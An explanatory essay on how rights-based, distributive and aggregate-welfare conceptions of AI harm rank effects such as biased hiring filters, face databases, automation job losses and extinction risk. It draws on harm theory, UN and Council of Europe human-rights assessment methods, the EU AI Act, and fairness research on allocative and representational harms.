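# Rights-based, distributive and aggregate-welfare conceptions of AI harm

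## What makes an effect of AI a harm?

AI harms are the bad effects that artificial intelligence has, or may come to have, on people and what they value. These effects vary widely. A hiring program turns down qualified applicants, a company builds a database of faces without asking anyone, a firm automates its call centre and dismisses the staff, and some researchers fear that a future system could kill everyone. Governments and companies cannot deal with everything at once, so they rank such effects, and to do so they need some view of what a harm is and what makes one harm worse than another. People who work on AI disagree about this. Human-rights lawyers mostly look for the breach of a duty owed to someone, fairness researchers for burdens that fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and economists for a fall in total well-being.

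Working definitions tend to obscure the difference. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI incidents, defines an AI harm as physical, psychological or "otherwise consequential damage" that individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment experience through the use or misuse of AI. This covers all the cases above but doesn't specify what counts as damage. The draft of the European Union's AI Act had the same gap. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal and notes that stakeholders had told the European Commission the word needed a definition.

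### Harming and wronging

Philosophers usually start with the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare contrast this with a historical account, on which harm means being worse off than before. If a warehouse worker's pay rises by 1% in a year when it would have risen by 3% without new scheduling software, she is better off than before, but on the counterfactual account the software has harmed her. The comparison can cover a single aspect of a person's situation or the whole of it. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes a football player who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. Her bonus pay may leave her better off overall, but the ankle injury is still a harm.

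Lawyers usually require more than a loss before they call something a harm. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that the criminal law should concern itself only with setbacks to a person's interests that also violate that person's rights. Henberg explains in *Taming the Beast*, a 1985 review of the book, that Feinberg chose interests over suffering because people can lose their reputation without ever finding out, while an unusually sensitive person may suffer from permissible conduct. In another essay, Feinberg grants that an earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but he holds that harm in the usual legal sense requires someone to "invade" an interest, which only human beings can do, alone or in organisations. If he is right, every AI harm in the legal sense traces back to a person or organisation that built, sold or used the system.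 *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025), a study of forecasting systems, adopts much the same definition (an unjust or wrongful setback to an interest) and extends it to collectives such as societies and ecosystems.

A person can also be wronged without being made worse off, since to wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to them. The standard example comes from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, and Healey (2017) discusses it at length in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock, naps in your bed in lint-free pajamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything clean. He has done you no harm, but almost everyone agrees that he has wronged you.

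The example is a problem for the view that an act wrongs a person only by setting back one of their interests. The philosopher David Owens responds that people also have an interest in an act's counting as a wrong against them unless they consent to it. Healey objects that this only restates what needs explaining. He prefers an indirect link between wrongs and interests. People's interests in privacy and control justify a general principle against using other people's beds. That principle gives each person a legitimate expectation, and the stranger wrongs you by violating it, even if the act has no further consequences. Healey's account seems more useful for AI because it explains how a company could wrong a person by copying her photograph into a database, even if she never hears of it and loses nothing by it.

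Wronging someone presupposes a duty owed to that person in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the usual analysis, which goes back to the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Ann has a claim that Ben do something exactly when Ben has a duty to Ann to do it. An employee's claim to her wages, for example, corresponds to her employer's duty to pay her. Some claims arise from contracts and bind one party, while others, such as a child's claim against abuse, exist without any agreement and bind everyone. Claim-holders often also have the power to waive their claims, which is how consent works. Scanning someone's face can breach a duty to that person without their consent but be permissible once they have agreed to it.

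### Worse off than what?

Every comparative account of harm needs a baseline, and choosing one is difficult. In a well-known example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than if he had received the clubs, so the counterfactual account counts him as harmed, which few people accept. Beckers and colleagues add the example of a waiter whose customer leaves no tip. Many people would call that a harm in the United States, where waiters live partly on tips, but not in much of Europe. The causal structure is the same in both places, and only the expectation of a tip differs.

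Their definition therefore puts the expectation into the model. They describe a situation by variables and equations, attach a utility to each possible outcome, and add a default utility *d*, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An act harms a person if two conditions hold:

- the utility of the actual outcome is below *d*;
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

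"Caused" here covers more than "would not have happened without". Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels were about to kill everyone in it anyway. The refugees would have died either way, so by the simple counterfactual test the bombing did no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow the modeller to hold some facts at their actual values while changing the act. If the modeller removes the bombing but holds fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, the refugees live, so the bombing counts as a cause of their deaths.

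Their self-driving car example shows how much the verdict then depends on the model. The car comes upon a stationary vehicle too late to give its driver, Bob, the ten-second warning he is supposed to get, so it steers into the safety fence. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. If the default utility is 1, the car has harmed him. The manufacturer replies that the only alternative was to do nothing, which would have been worse. If so, the harm is not "strict harm" under the definition. Bob says the car could also have alerted him at once, and that he would then have swerved and escaped unhurt. If the model includes that option and assumes Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition does not settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about which options the manufacturer should have built in.

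The baseline can even reverse a ranking. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*)),

where *u*(*o*) is the utility of what happened and *u*(*o*′) that of the alternative outcome; if there are several alternatives, the largest figure counts. A doctor can prescribe a drug that keeps a patient stable, at utility 0.5, or operate, which cures the patient (utility 1) except for a chance *p* of death (utility 0). Let *p* be 10%. If the default is full health, the drug does 0.5 of harm and surgery an expected 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has lived with the drug for years and the default is 0.5, the drug does no harm and surgery does 0.05. Nothing about the treatments has changed.

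Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), instead measure harm against what would have happened under a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines has taken the default action, and so counts as having done no harm even when the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival notion of strict harm is essentially their own, except that it takes the largest harm over all possible default actions and adds a cut-off. Both accounts need somebody to say what is normal or expected, so they differ less than the dispute suggests.

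Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, goes further and considers a moral baseline, on which the victim is worse off than if the other party had acted as he should have. His view of rescue is similar. He holds that a bystander who could easily pull someone out of the water but walks away does harm, because the rescue would only restore the person to their normal level, whereas a gift of $100 would lift them above it. With a moral baseline, though, nobody can measure the harm until they have settled what the other party's duties were. This matters when, for example, an AI system misses an operable tumour and the family compares the result with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital compares it with the best policy available to it.

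### Three conceptions

The three conceptions of AI harm differ partly in the baseline they use. On the rights-based conception, an AI harm is a breach of a duty that a person, company or state owes to someone entitled to its performance. The baseline is a world in which the party that owed the duty fulfilled it. Human-rights lawyers and data-protection regulators tend to think this way. On the distributive conception, an AI harm is assessed by who bears it and how people share the burdens and benefits, so the comparison is between people or groups. This conception is common among algorithmic fairness researchers and among political philosophers who debate whether the worst off should have priority or whether it is sufficient that everyone has enough. On the aggregate-welfare conception, an AI harm is a fall in total well-being, usually weighted by probability, compared with what another course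 of action would have produced. Economists who do cost-benefit analysis use this conception, as do many longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in present decisions.

People mix these types of reasoning. Some economists give more weight to a dollar lost by a poor household than to a dollar lost by a rich one. A longtermist can care about extinction because of what the living owe to earlier generations, without ever putting a price on a life. Courts that protect rights also balance them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the Act weighs the rights of affected people against legitimate purposes, including a company's freedom to do business, though the Act bans some uses outright, such as emotion recognition at work. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) finds that the Act gives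 rights limited attention because it is fundamentally a product-safety law. Formal work on harm also combines approaches. Beckers and colleagues sum the harm to individuals, then add a penalty if the average harm in some identifiable group exceeds the general average by a set margin.

### One invented list, ranked three times

The following list is invented. It describes a country of 100 million people, and its round numbers serve only to make the arithmetic easy.

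- (a) A hiring filter wrongly rejects 50,000 qualified members of a minority. Each loses $4,000, which makes $200 million.
- (b) A company puts everyone's face into a database without consent. Each person would have paid $1 to stay out, which makes $100 million.
- (c) Automation costs 1 million workers $60,000 each, or $60 billion, and saves customers $90 billion.
- (d) There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI system kills everyone. That is 100,000 expected deaths, and at $10 million a life it comes to $1 trillion.

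The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

If we add up all the gains and losses, (d) is the largest harm, at 5,000 times the size of (a), followed by (a) and (b). On this measure (c) is not a harm, because it leaves the country $30 billion better off. The probability of (d) would have to fall below 1 in 5 million before (a) overtook it. The result for (c) is much more sensitive to assumptions, since an economist who counts a dollar lost by a dismissed worker as more than one and a half dollars saved by a customer will call it a loss.

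A measure of gaps between groups detects (a) and (c). In (c), a million people lose $60,000 each, while the savings come to $900 per person nationwide. Which of the two ranks higher depends on the groups compared. The gap per person is larger in (c), but a measure limited to protected groups detects only (a), unless the dismissed workers also come disproportionately from one of those groups. Items (b) and (d) leave no gap because they affect everyone equally. That result is awkward for (d), and someone who holds the distributive conception would presumably want to add another principle rather than accept it.

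Under a rights test, (a) and (b) are both breaches, assuming that applicants have a claim against discrimination and that people have a claim over the use of their faces. The $1 in (b) is irrelevant, as the state of the mattress is in the case of the nap. Human-rights practice would rank the two by severity, which covers how grave an impact is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. Item (c) may not be a breach if the dismissals are lawful, however large the loss, because a worker has a claim to the wages she has earned and any notice the law promises, but usually not to the job itself. For (d), the lawyer has to ask whether imposing a risk breaches a duty before anything has gone wrong, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues report that legal scholars and philosophers still disagree on whether such a risk is itself a harm.

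Real rankings have the same problem of a common scale. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts scored 24 AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers shared the highest average, 3.49. "Catastrophic" could mean more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or a civilisation-scale intangible loss. Treating the first two thresholds as equal implies $100,000 a life, a hundredth of the figure in the invented list. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to count. They also asked who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible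 for it, which comes close to the distributive and rights-based questions, but they kept the answers separate from the severity scores. The scale did not cover harm to AI systems, so the researchers told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights for that risk. Several experts replied that their scores reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a judgement of how much the risk matters.

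## How do human-rights lawyers rank AI harms?

Human-rights lawyers rank AI harms using a test from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which covers companies in general and doesn't mention AI. It gives states a duty to protect people against human-rights abuses by companies and others, gives companies a responsibility to respect human rights, and calls for remedies for breaches. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed it that June, but it creates no new international law. The corporate responsibility applies to companies of every size and is separate from legal liability. Complying with local law is not always enough to meet it.

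"Human rights" here means at least the rights in the Universal Declaration, the two main UN covenants and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization. A company has to consider all of them, since it could affect almost any. It also cannot offset a breach by doing good elsewhere. If a developer took patients' records without permission, the help its model gives thousands of doctors does not make up for that, though an economist would weigh the benefit against the harm.

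### Due diligence

Companies are supposed to find and deal with the harm they do through human rights due diligence. Unlike ordinary risk management, it has to cover risks to people as well as risks to the company. A company should:

- identify actual and possible effects on people's rights, before a product launch or other major decision and at intervals afterwards;
- act on what it finds, and give someone the responsibility and the budget to do so;
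- track whether the response works, partly by asking the people affected;
- communicate what it has done, in a formal report if the risks are severe;
- remedy harm that has already happened, if it caused or contributed to it.

How a company should act depends on its part in the harm. If an employer buys a hiring filter that rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, the employer causes the harm and should stop. A developer that trained the filter on biased records contributes to the harm, so it should correct its own part and press the employer to deal with the rest. A cloud provider that only hosts the filter may be linked to the harm without contributing to it. It should use whatever leverage it has. If that fails, it should consider ending the contract, after checking whether doing so would cause further harm.

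### The severity test

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its human-rights impacts at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make irreparable. The Principles define severity by scale, scope and irremediable character.

Scale means how grave the effect is for the person who suffers it, though in ordinary speech the word suggests how many people are affected. A wrongful arrest after a false face match has greater scale than an offensive advertisement that millions of people see.

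Scope is the number of people affected. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a guide to assessing AI from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. In this guide, scope also includes how long the effects last and what proportion of a group they reach. For example, an algorithm that allocates welfare benefits may affect a small part of the population but most of its poorest members.

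Remediability is whether people can get back to the position they were in, or an equivalent one. An employer can reconsider a rejected job application, but nobody can give back a year in detention. The same harm may also be harder to undo for people with fewer resources.

Human-rights lawyers consider likelihood after severity, using it to order impacts of similar severity. One reason is that multiplying severity by probability could rank a grave but unlikely harm below a trivial one that happens every day. Another is that a company can return later to a harm that it can still put right. With a new system, the company also usually knows more about how bad a false arrest would be than about how often one will happen. The drawback is that a company may spend its money on grave harms that almost never occur. The Council of Europe gives likelihood more influence by using relative probability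 and severity together to set priorities.

### An assessment, step by step

An employer could use HUDERIA to assess the hiring filter in item (a) of the invented list before using it. The team would first describe what the filter is for, what data it learned from, how far recruiters can overrule it and whether the industry has a history of discrimination. It would then list the applicants as rights-holders, particularly members of the minority, who may appear in the training data rarely or mostly as failed candidates.

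The next step connects effects with rights. A wrongful rejection affects the rights to non-discrimination and to work. Collecting CVs affects privacy, and a refusal without reasons makes it harder to seek a remedy. The employer may decide to stop at this point. HUDERIA includes "zero questions" about whether to use the system at all, such as whether the existing process would do the job better and whether the data are good enough to avoid harmful bias. The assessment can also end here if the likely effects are insignificant.

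Otherwise the team makes an initial estimate of scale, scope, reversibility and probability for each effect and each group, and revises it after any consultation. Applicants might point out, for example, that the filter penalises gaps in employment, which are common among recent migrants. Consultation is optional under HUDERIA, and a team that consults first considers how its members' backgrounds limit what they notice. The UN Principles call for "meaningful consultation" suited to the company's size, or advice from independent experts if consultation is impossible.

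The scores then guide mitigation. For a biased recruitment system, Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* mentions adjusting the algorithm or adding human controls. Neither measure helps applicants the system has already rejected. They need a remedy, such as a new review or compensation, and a way to complain without having to know how the system works. The employer should repeat the assessment when it retrains the system or uses it for a different kind of job.

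### Three instruments

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain other systems. The last group is mainly lenders that score credit and insurers that price life and health cover. A private firm that uses an AI filter to screen applicants for its own jobs would normally be exempt, even though the Act classes recruitment as high-risk.

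The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, and which categories of people it will affect. It must also set out the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The Act prescribes no scoring method, but it requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, with an automated tool to help deployers fill it in. Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, point out that this could mean anything from a simple checklist to software that carries out the assessment. They also find a large overlap with the data protection impact assessments that EU law already requires. Of the Act's 25 high-risk conditions, 22 also require one, and the other three may.

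The Article 27 duty has not started. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The December 2027 date should apply to Article 27, because it concerns the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, not AI built into regulated products.

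HUDERIA is voluntary, and public bodies and companies can adopt all or part of it. It covers the whole life of a system, from design to use, and includes effects on democracy and the rule of law that may not breach any one person's rights. It grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) describes that version, in which a questionnaire automatically generated a report listing the team's next steps. Teams also had to build an "assurance case", a structured argument with evidence that they had met their goals. The method that the Council of Europe adopted ends with a mitigation plan and lets organisations choose whether to score risks with numbers, words or both. This makes it easier to adopt, but two organisations could both use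 it properly and produce rankings that can't be compared.

Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, apply the UN factors to a model's outputs. An evaluator chooses a task in which the outputs could affect a right, designs metrics for scale, scope and likelihood, and interprets the results for each right. They tested the method on headline writing, because newsrooms already use language models for it and many readers see only the headline. They collected articles from 14 news organisations about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote headlines for the articles, using 12 versions of the instruction.

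For the right of access to information, Raman and colleagues checked whether each headline corrected the claim. They found that 53.3% of headlines corrected it explicitly, 28.2% discredited it implicitly, and 18.5% left it uncorrected. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the claim uncorrected least often (13.8%) and Llama 4 Maverick most often (24.8%). To measure scope, the researchers counted how many uncorrected headlines named the group under attack. Claude's referred to ethnicity most often (72.8%) and GPT-4o's least often (51.9%). Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude reduces the likelihood and scale of harm but increases its scope.

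The figures support a milder conclusion. About 10% of all Claude's headlines both left the claim uncorrected and referred to ethnicity (72.8% of 13.8%). No model had a lower ethnicity rate than GPT-4o, so Llama's share must be at least 12.9%. Claude therefore also did better than Llama on the combined measure.

To assess freedom of thought, Raman and colleagues measured whether the models changed the political slant of the original headline. The models rarely changed it significantly, amplifying the slant in 3.0% of cases and reversing it in 0.2%, though all five mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did. The researchers nevertheless rate harm to freedom of thought as high in likelihood and scale and medium in scope. They rate harm to access to information as high in scope and medium in likelihood and scale. They have no formula for turning the metrics into these ratings,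 and acknowledge that doing so requires judgement about context. They leave remediability out of the metrics because it depends on who is using the model, and they warn that results from one American political story may not apply to healthcare or law.

### Scoring the invented list

The same test can rank the invented list, using the scores from 1 to 4 below, which are also invented. In (a), discrimination in hiring is grave and affects 50,000 people. An employer can reconsider them but can't give back the months they lost. In (b), the intrusion is milder but affects the whole population, and the company can delete its database but not every copy. Both harms have already happened, so they get the top score for likelihood. In (d), there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies.

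| Item | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Severity (sum) | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hiring filter | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| (b) Face database | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| (d) Extinction risk | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

Ranking by severity puts (d) first and (a) last. A lawyer who gives gravity more weight than the number of people affected would put (a) above (b), and neither the UN Principles nor HUDERIA rules that out. Multiplying severity by likelihood moves (d) from first to last. Multiplying the three severity factors together, instead of adding them, puts (d) second.

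These reversals come from treating ranks as quantities. Multiplying the scores treats the face database (likelihood 4) as four times as likely as extinction (likelihood 1), when it is a thousand times as likely. It also treats 100 million people (scope 4) as twice as many as 50,000 (scope 2), when they are 2,000 times as many. Scores like these can rank harms on one factor at a time, but their products mean very little.

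### Can a right go on a scale?

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and it covers harms to fundamental rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* cites several legal scholars, including Gellert, Yeung and Bygrave, who worry that measuring the value of a right is a contradiction. Yeung and Bygrave see rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do, and it is not obvious how to measure such a boundary. The European Commission accepted part of this objection in its impact assessment for the Act, which stated that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money.

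*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* replies that a law that treats systems differently has to classify them somehow, and that courts already measure interference with rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Judges also assess how serious an interference is before they decide whether it is proportionate. The €400 award is weaker evidence than it looks, since damages compensate one person and need not measure the importance of data protection. But interferences can be put in order without pricing them, and a series of judgments in which one right prevails over another gradually reveals such an order.

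Probability still has to come in somewhere. The simplest way to combine it with severity is expected risk,

expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*),

where *P*(*E*) is the probability of each possible harm *E* and *s*(*E*) its severity. On this formula an extreme harm counts as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough. The Act doesn't seem to work this way. For instance, it bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and doesn't first ask how likely harm is. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* infers that the Act takes a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators look at probability only once a system is severe enough to concern them. It allows a very low probability to move a system from the banned category to the regulated one. That seems sensible, but it also means that rights are less absolute than the talk of boundaries suggests.

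Companies can also choose a convenient probability. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, and people hold 10 million conversations a year. About ten people a year would be seriously harmed, but a provider that wants a low rating can quote only the risk per conversation. It can also collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* calls this "risk hacking" and recommends asking for estimates under several interpretations. Providers could do this under the Act because it lets them declare that a system in a high-risk area poses no significant risk.

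Ferrigno and colleagues prefer a qualitative method. The assessor describes the situations in which the system will operate, from the general (AI in law enforcement) to the specific (face recognition), and asks which legal obligations it might breach and which rights it would promote or set back. Where rights conflict, the assessor weighs them by proportionality, and a new fact or a better argument can overturn the conclusion. A rejected applicant could challenge this reasoning more easily than a score of 28. But a regulator with 500 systems to inspect and enough staff for 50 still has to decide which to inspect first. The critics have a strong case against using prices and multiplication, but a much weaker one against ranking harms by severity.

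### Assessments in practice

An assessment is not much use if another assessor would reach a different result. In Raman and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled a sample of 120 generated headlines and agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.80. An automatic keyword method matched their labels 79% of the time. However, the two researchers had designed the categories themselves, and it is easier to agree on whether a headline contains a correction than on whether a harm is grave.

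Data protection assessments have a longer record. Pandit and Rintamäki counted 94 different conditions that trigger one, drawn from EU rules and the lists of 30 regulators, so the same activity may require an assessment in one country but not in another. If the remaining risk is high, the company must consult the regulator, which can order it to stop processing the data. Courts can also intervene. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, reports that a Chilean environmental court required the assessment of a data centre project in Cerrillos to include the project's effects on the climate. Without such outside pressure, a company may treat assessment as public relations, a danger that Raman and colleagues see in their own framework.

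### What the method misses

A severity score leaves out the people who would have benefited from a system. Suppose a hospital shelves a tool for reading scans because it performs badly for one ethnic group. Patients whose cancers it would have caught lose a great deal, but the hospital has probably breached no duty to them. HUDERIA partly accounts for these patients, since its zero questions include whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but this is hard to reconcile with the UN rule against offsetting. A rights lawyer could reply that states must fulfil rights as well as respect them, so the patients may have a claim against the health system even if they have none against the developer. That reply is stronger when the lost benefit is medical care than when it is something like cheaper groceries.

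The method also misses losses that breach no right, such as those of the lawfully dismissed workers in item (c). Marciniak similarly argues that the concentration of AI in a few large companies is not in itself a violation. The risk to rights is greatest when people depend on a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective review. In parts of London, data centres compete with new housing for limited grid capacity, which has delayed some housing. Families who wait longer for a home are worse off, but households have no unconditional right to electricity ahead of industrial customers.

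Item (d) has the highest severity score on the list, yet it might not appear in any company's assessment. Due diligence covers specific effects on specific people from a company's operations and business relationships. A town council that uses AI to process benefit claims has no reason to consider human extinction, and a developer may say that its model adds little to a danger that many developers create together. HUDERIA does include questions about cumulative effects and systems that operate alongside each other, and Ferrigno and colleagues argue that general-purpose models with systemic risks call for a wider range of scenarios than other high-risk systems. But nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by counting past cases, and the severity score is the same whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The state's duty to protect people against harm by third parties is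 the UN duty that fits this case best, because a government can consider all the developers at once.

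## How do fairness researchers decide who is harmed?

Fairness researchers usually decide whom an AI system harms by asking whether it treats some social group, such as women or an ethnic minority, worse than others. Since 2017 they have distinguished two kinds of harm. In an allocative harm, a system withholds a resource or an opportunity from some people or groups, as when a bank's software keeps refusing mortgages to women. In a representational harm, a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a social group. Google Photos did this when it labelled Black people as "gorillas", although the label did not itself deny anyone a loan or a job.

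### Origins of the distinction

*The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, drew the distinction. Crawford presented it that year to about 8,000 people at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, she said the four had analysed earlier computer-science papers on bias, which called a system biased if it denied people a job, bail or credit. By that definition, an image search for "CEO" would not count as biased even though it returns mostly white men in suits and the first woman is often a Barbie doll.

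Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reports how Crawford connected the two kinds of harm in her talk. She cited a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for "black-sounding" names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see such an advertisement and reject the applicant, so a representational harm can lead to an allocative one. Crawford added that linking Black people with crime is a harm even when nobody is hiring. Packt Hub's notes on the talk attribute all allocative harm to representation. That seems too strong, since a delivery service might serve poor districts badly simply because they are far from its warehouses.

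### Subtypes

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, expanded the two kinds to five. The additions are quality-of-service harms, in which a system works less well for some groups; interpersonal harms, such as a loss of privacy or control; and social-system harms, which affect society as a whole. Allocative harm covers both lost opportunities and lost money. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, gives as examples housing advertisements that never reach racial minorities, and a lawsuit by LGBTQ video makers who alleged that YouTube had wrongly flagged their work as adult content and cost them advertising revenue. Kong also describes four common types of representational harm:

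- Stereotyping ties a group to a fixed trait or role. Translation engines have turned "She is a doctor" into "He is a doctor" after a detour through Turkish, whose pronouns have no gender.
- Demeaning portrays a group as lower in status. When Kong's team asked Korean language models for a story about a murder, a Pakistani and a Canadian, the models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit.
- Erasure leaves a group out. A 2022 study found that searches for "lesbian wedding" mostly returned heterosexual weddings.
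- Reification treats a social category as natural and fixed. Airport body scanners make staff choose "male" or "female", and often raise an alarm over nonbinary travellers whichever they choose.

These types of harm overlap. Kong counts the poor performance of face recognition on Black women as both erasure and demeaning. It is also a quality-of-service harm, and it becomes an allocative one if people need a face match to collect a benefit.

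Researchers disagree about whether an accurate association can be harmful. Kong argues that a model that always pictures chief executives as men reinforces the expectation that men hold power, even though most chief executives are men. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, are more cautious. A model that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may reflect the economy accurately, and a government could use that information to widen access to credit. If developers remove the association, some people may get loans without the support they need.

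### From scores to decisions

Allocative harm is relatively easy to measure because researchers can count who gets what. They compare the share of each group that a system selects, or the share of each group's qualified members that it selects. If a hiring filter accepts 30% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women, the gap is 10 percentage points. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the fairness-testing package Fairlearn, recommends the package mainly for allocation and quality-of-service harms because these are the easiest to measure.

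In practice, though, auditors often measure a model's scores rather than the decisions that follow. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether bias measured in the scores predicts bias in the decisions, using ten open-weight language models from 2023 and 2024. In one task, the models judged whether résumés suited a job. The résumés varied in quality and carried names that signalled gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. In the other task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. The researchers then simulated many rounds in which the highest-scoring candidates won a few places, and checked whether common bias metrics had predicted the gaps in selection rates.

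The difference between groups' average scores predicted the gaps well for essays (a correlation of 0.89) but barely at all for résumés (0.13), and the common metrics often rated more biased models as fairer. In a hypothetical example, group A's three candidates score 90, 45 and 45, and group B's score 70, 60 and 50. Both groups average 60, so the metric shows no bias, but if there is only one job, it goes to group A's top scorer.

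Cyberey and colleagues recommend a different metric, the rank-biserial correlation. Across all pairs of one candidate from each group, it is the share in which the model ranks A's candidate higher minus the share in which B's candidate ranks higher. The metric's correlation with the selection gaps was 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays. It can also mislead. In the invented example, A's candidate ranks higher in three of the nine pairs and B's in six, so the metric indicates a bias against A, even though A's candidate gets the only job.

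The decisions in this experiment were simulated, and the models are weak by current standards. But the metrics at least started from scores for résumés. A test that only looks for stereotypes in text is even further from a hiring decision.

The format of the question also affects which groups a model favours. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models allocate scarce resources, found that models favoured claimants from ethnic minorities when rating each claimant separately, but penalised some groups when ranking claimants side by side. Two charities using the same model could therefore end up with opposite biases if one rated claimants and the other ranked them.

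### What does an output do?

Representational harm is harder to count, because researchers first need a theory of what an output does. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) borrows one from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished the words of an utterance, the act the speaker performs with them, and the effects on the world. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question, but the act is a request, and the effect may be that someone passes the salt. Applying this distinction to a model's outputs, the paper classes stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts and locates the harm in their effect, which is to entrench a hierarchy that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others.

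Some fairness researchers define a stereotyping output as one that presents a group's members as alike, presents them as different from other people, and treats some trait as a test of authentic membership. "Gay men are not very masculine" meets all three conditions. A stereotype need not be hostile, so praise for a "model minority" also counts. A demeaning output also sets a group apart, but does not make a trait the test of membership. An erasing output denies differences that matter, as in the claim that bisexuality isn't real.

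The taxonomy then lists finer patterns under each act. For example, calling a group babies, asking why its members are always whining and saying they need discipline are separate patterns that all treat adults as children. Annotators can look for these patterns in a model's outputs, and anyone who disputes the result can say whether they object to the definition or to the counting. The link to harm is the weak point, because counting outputs measures only what the system does. The harm follows by definition, since Corvi and colleagues hold that a hierarchy becomes more entrenched as soon as a system produces such an output.

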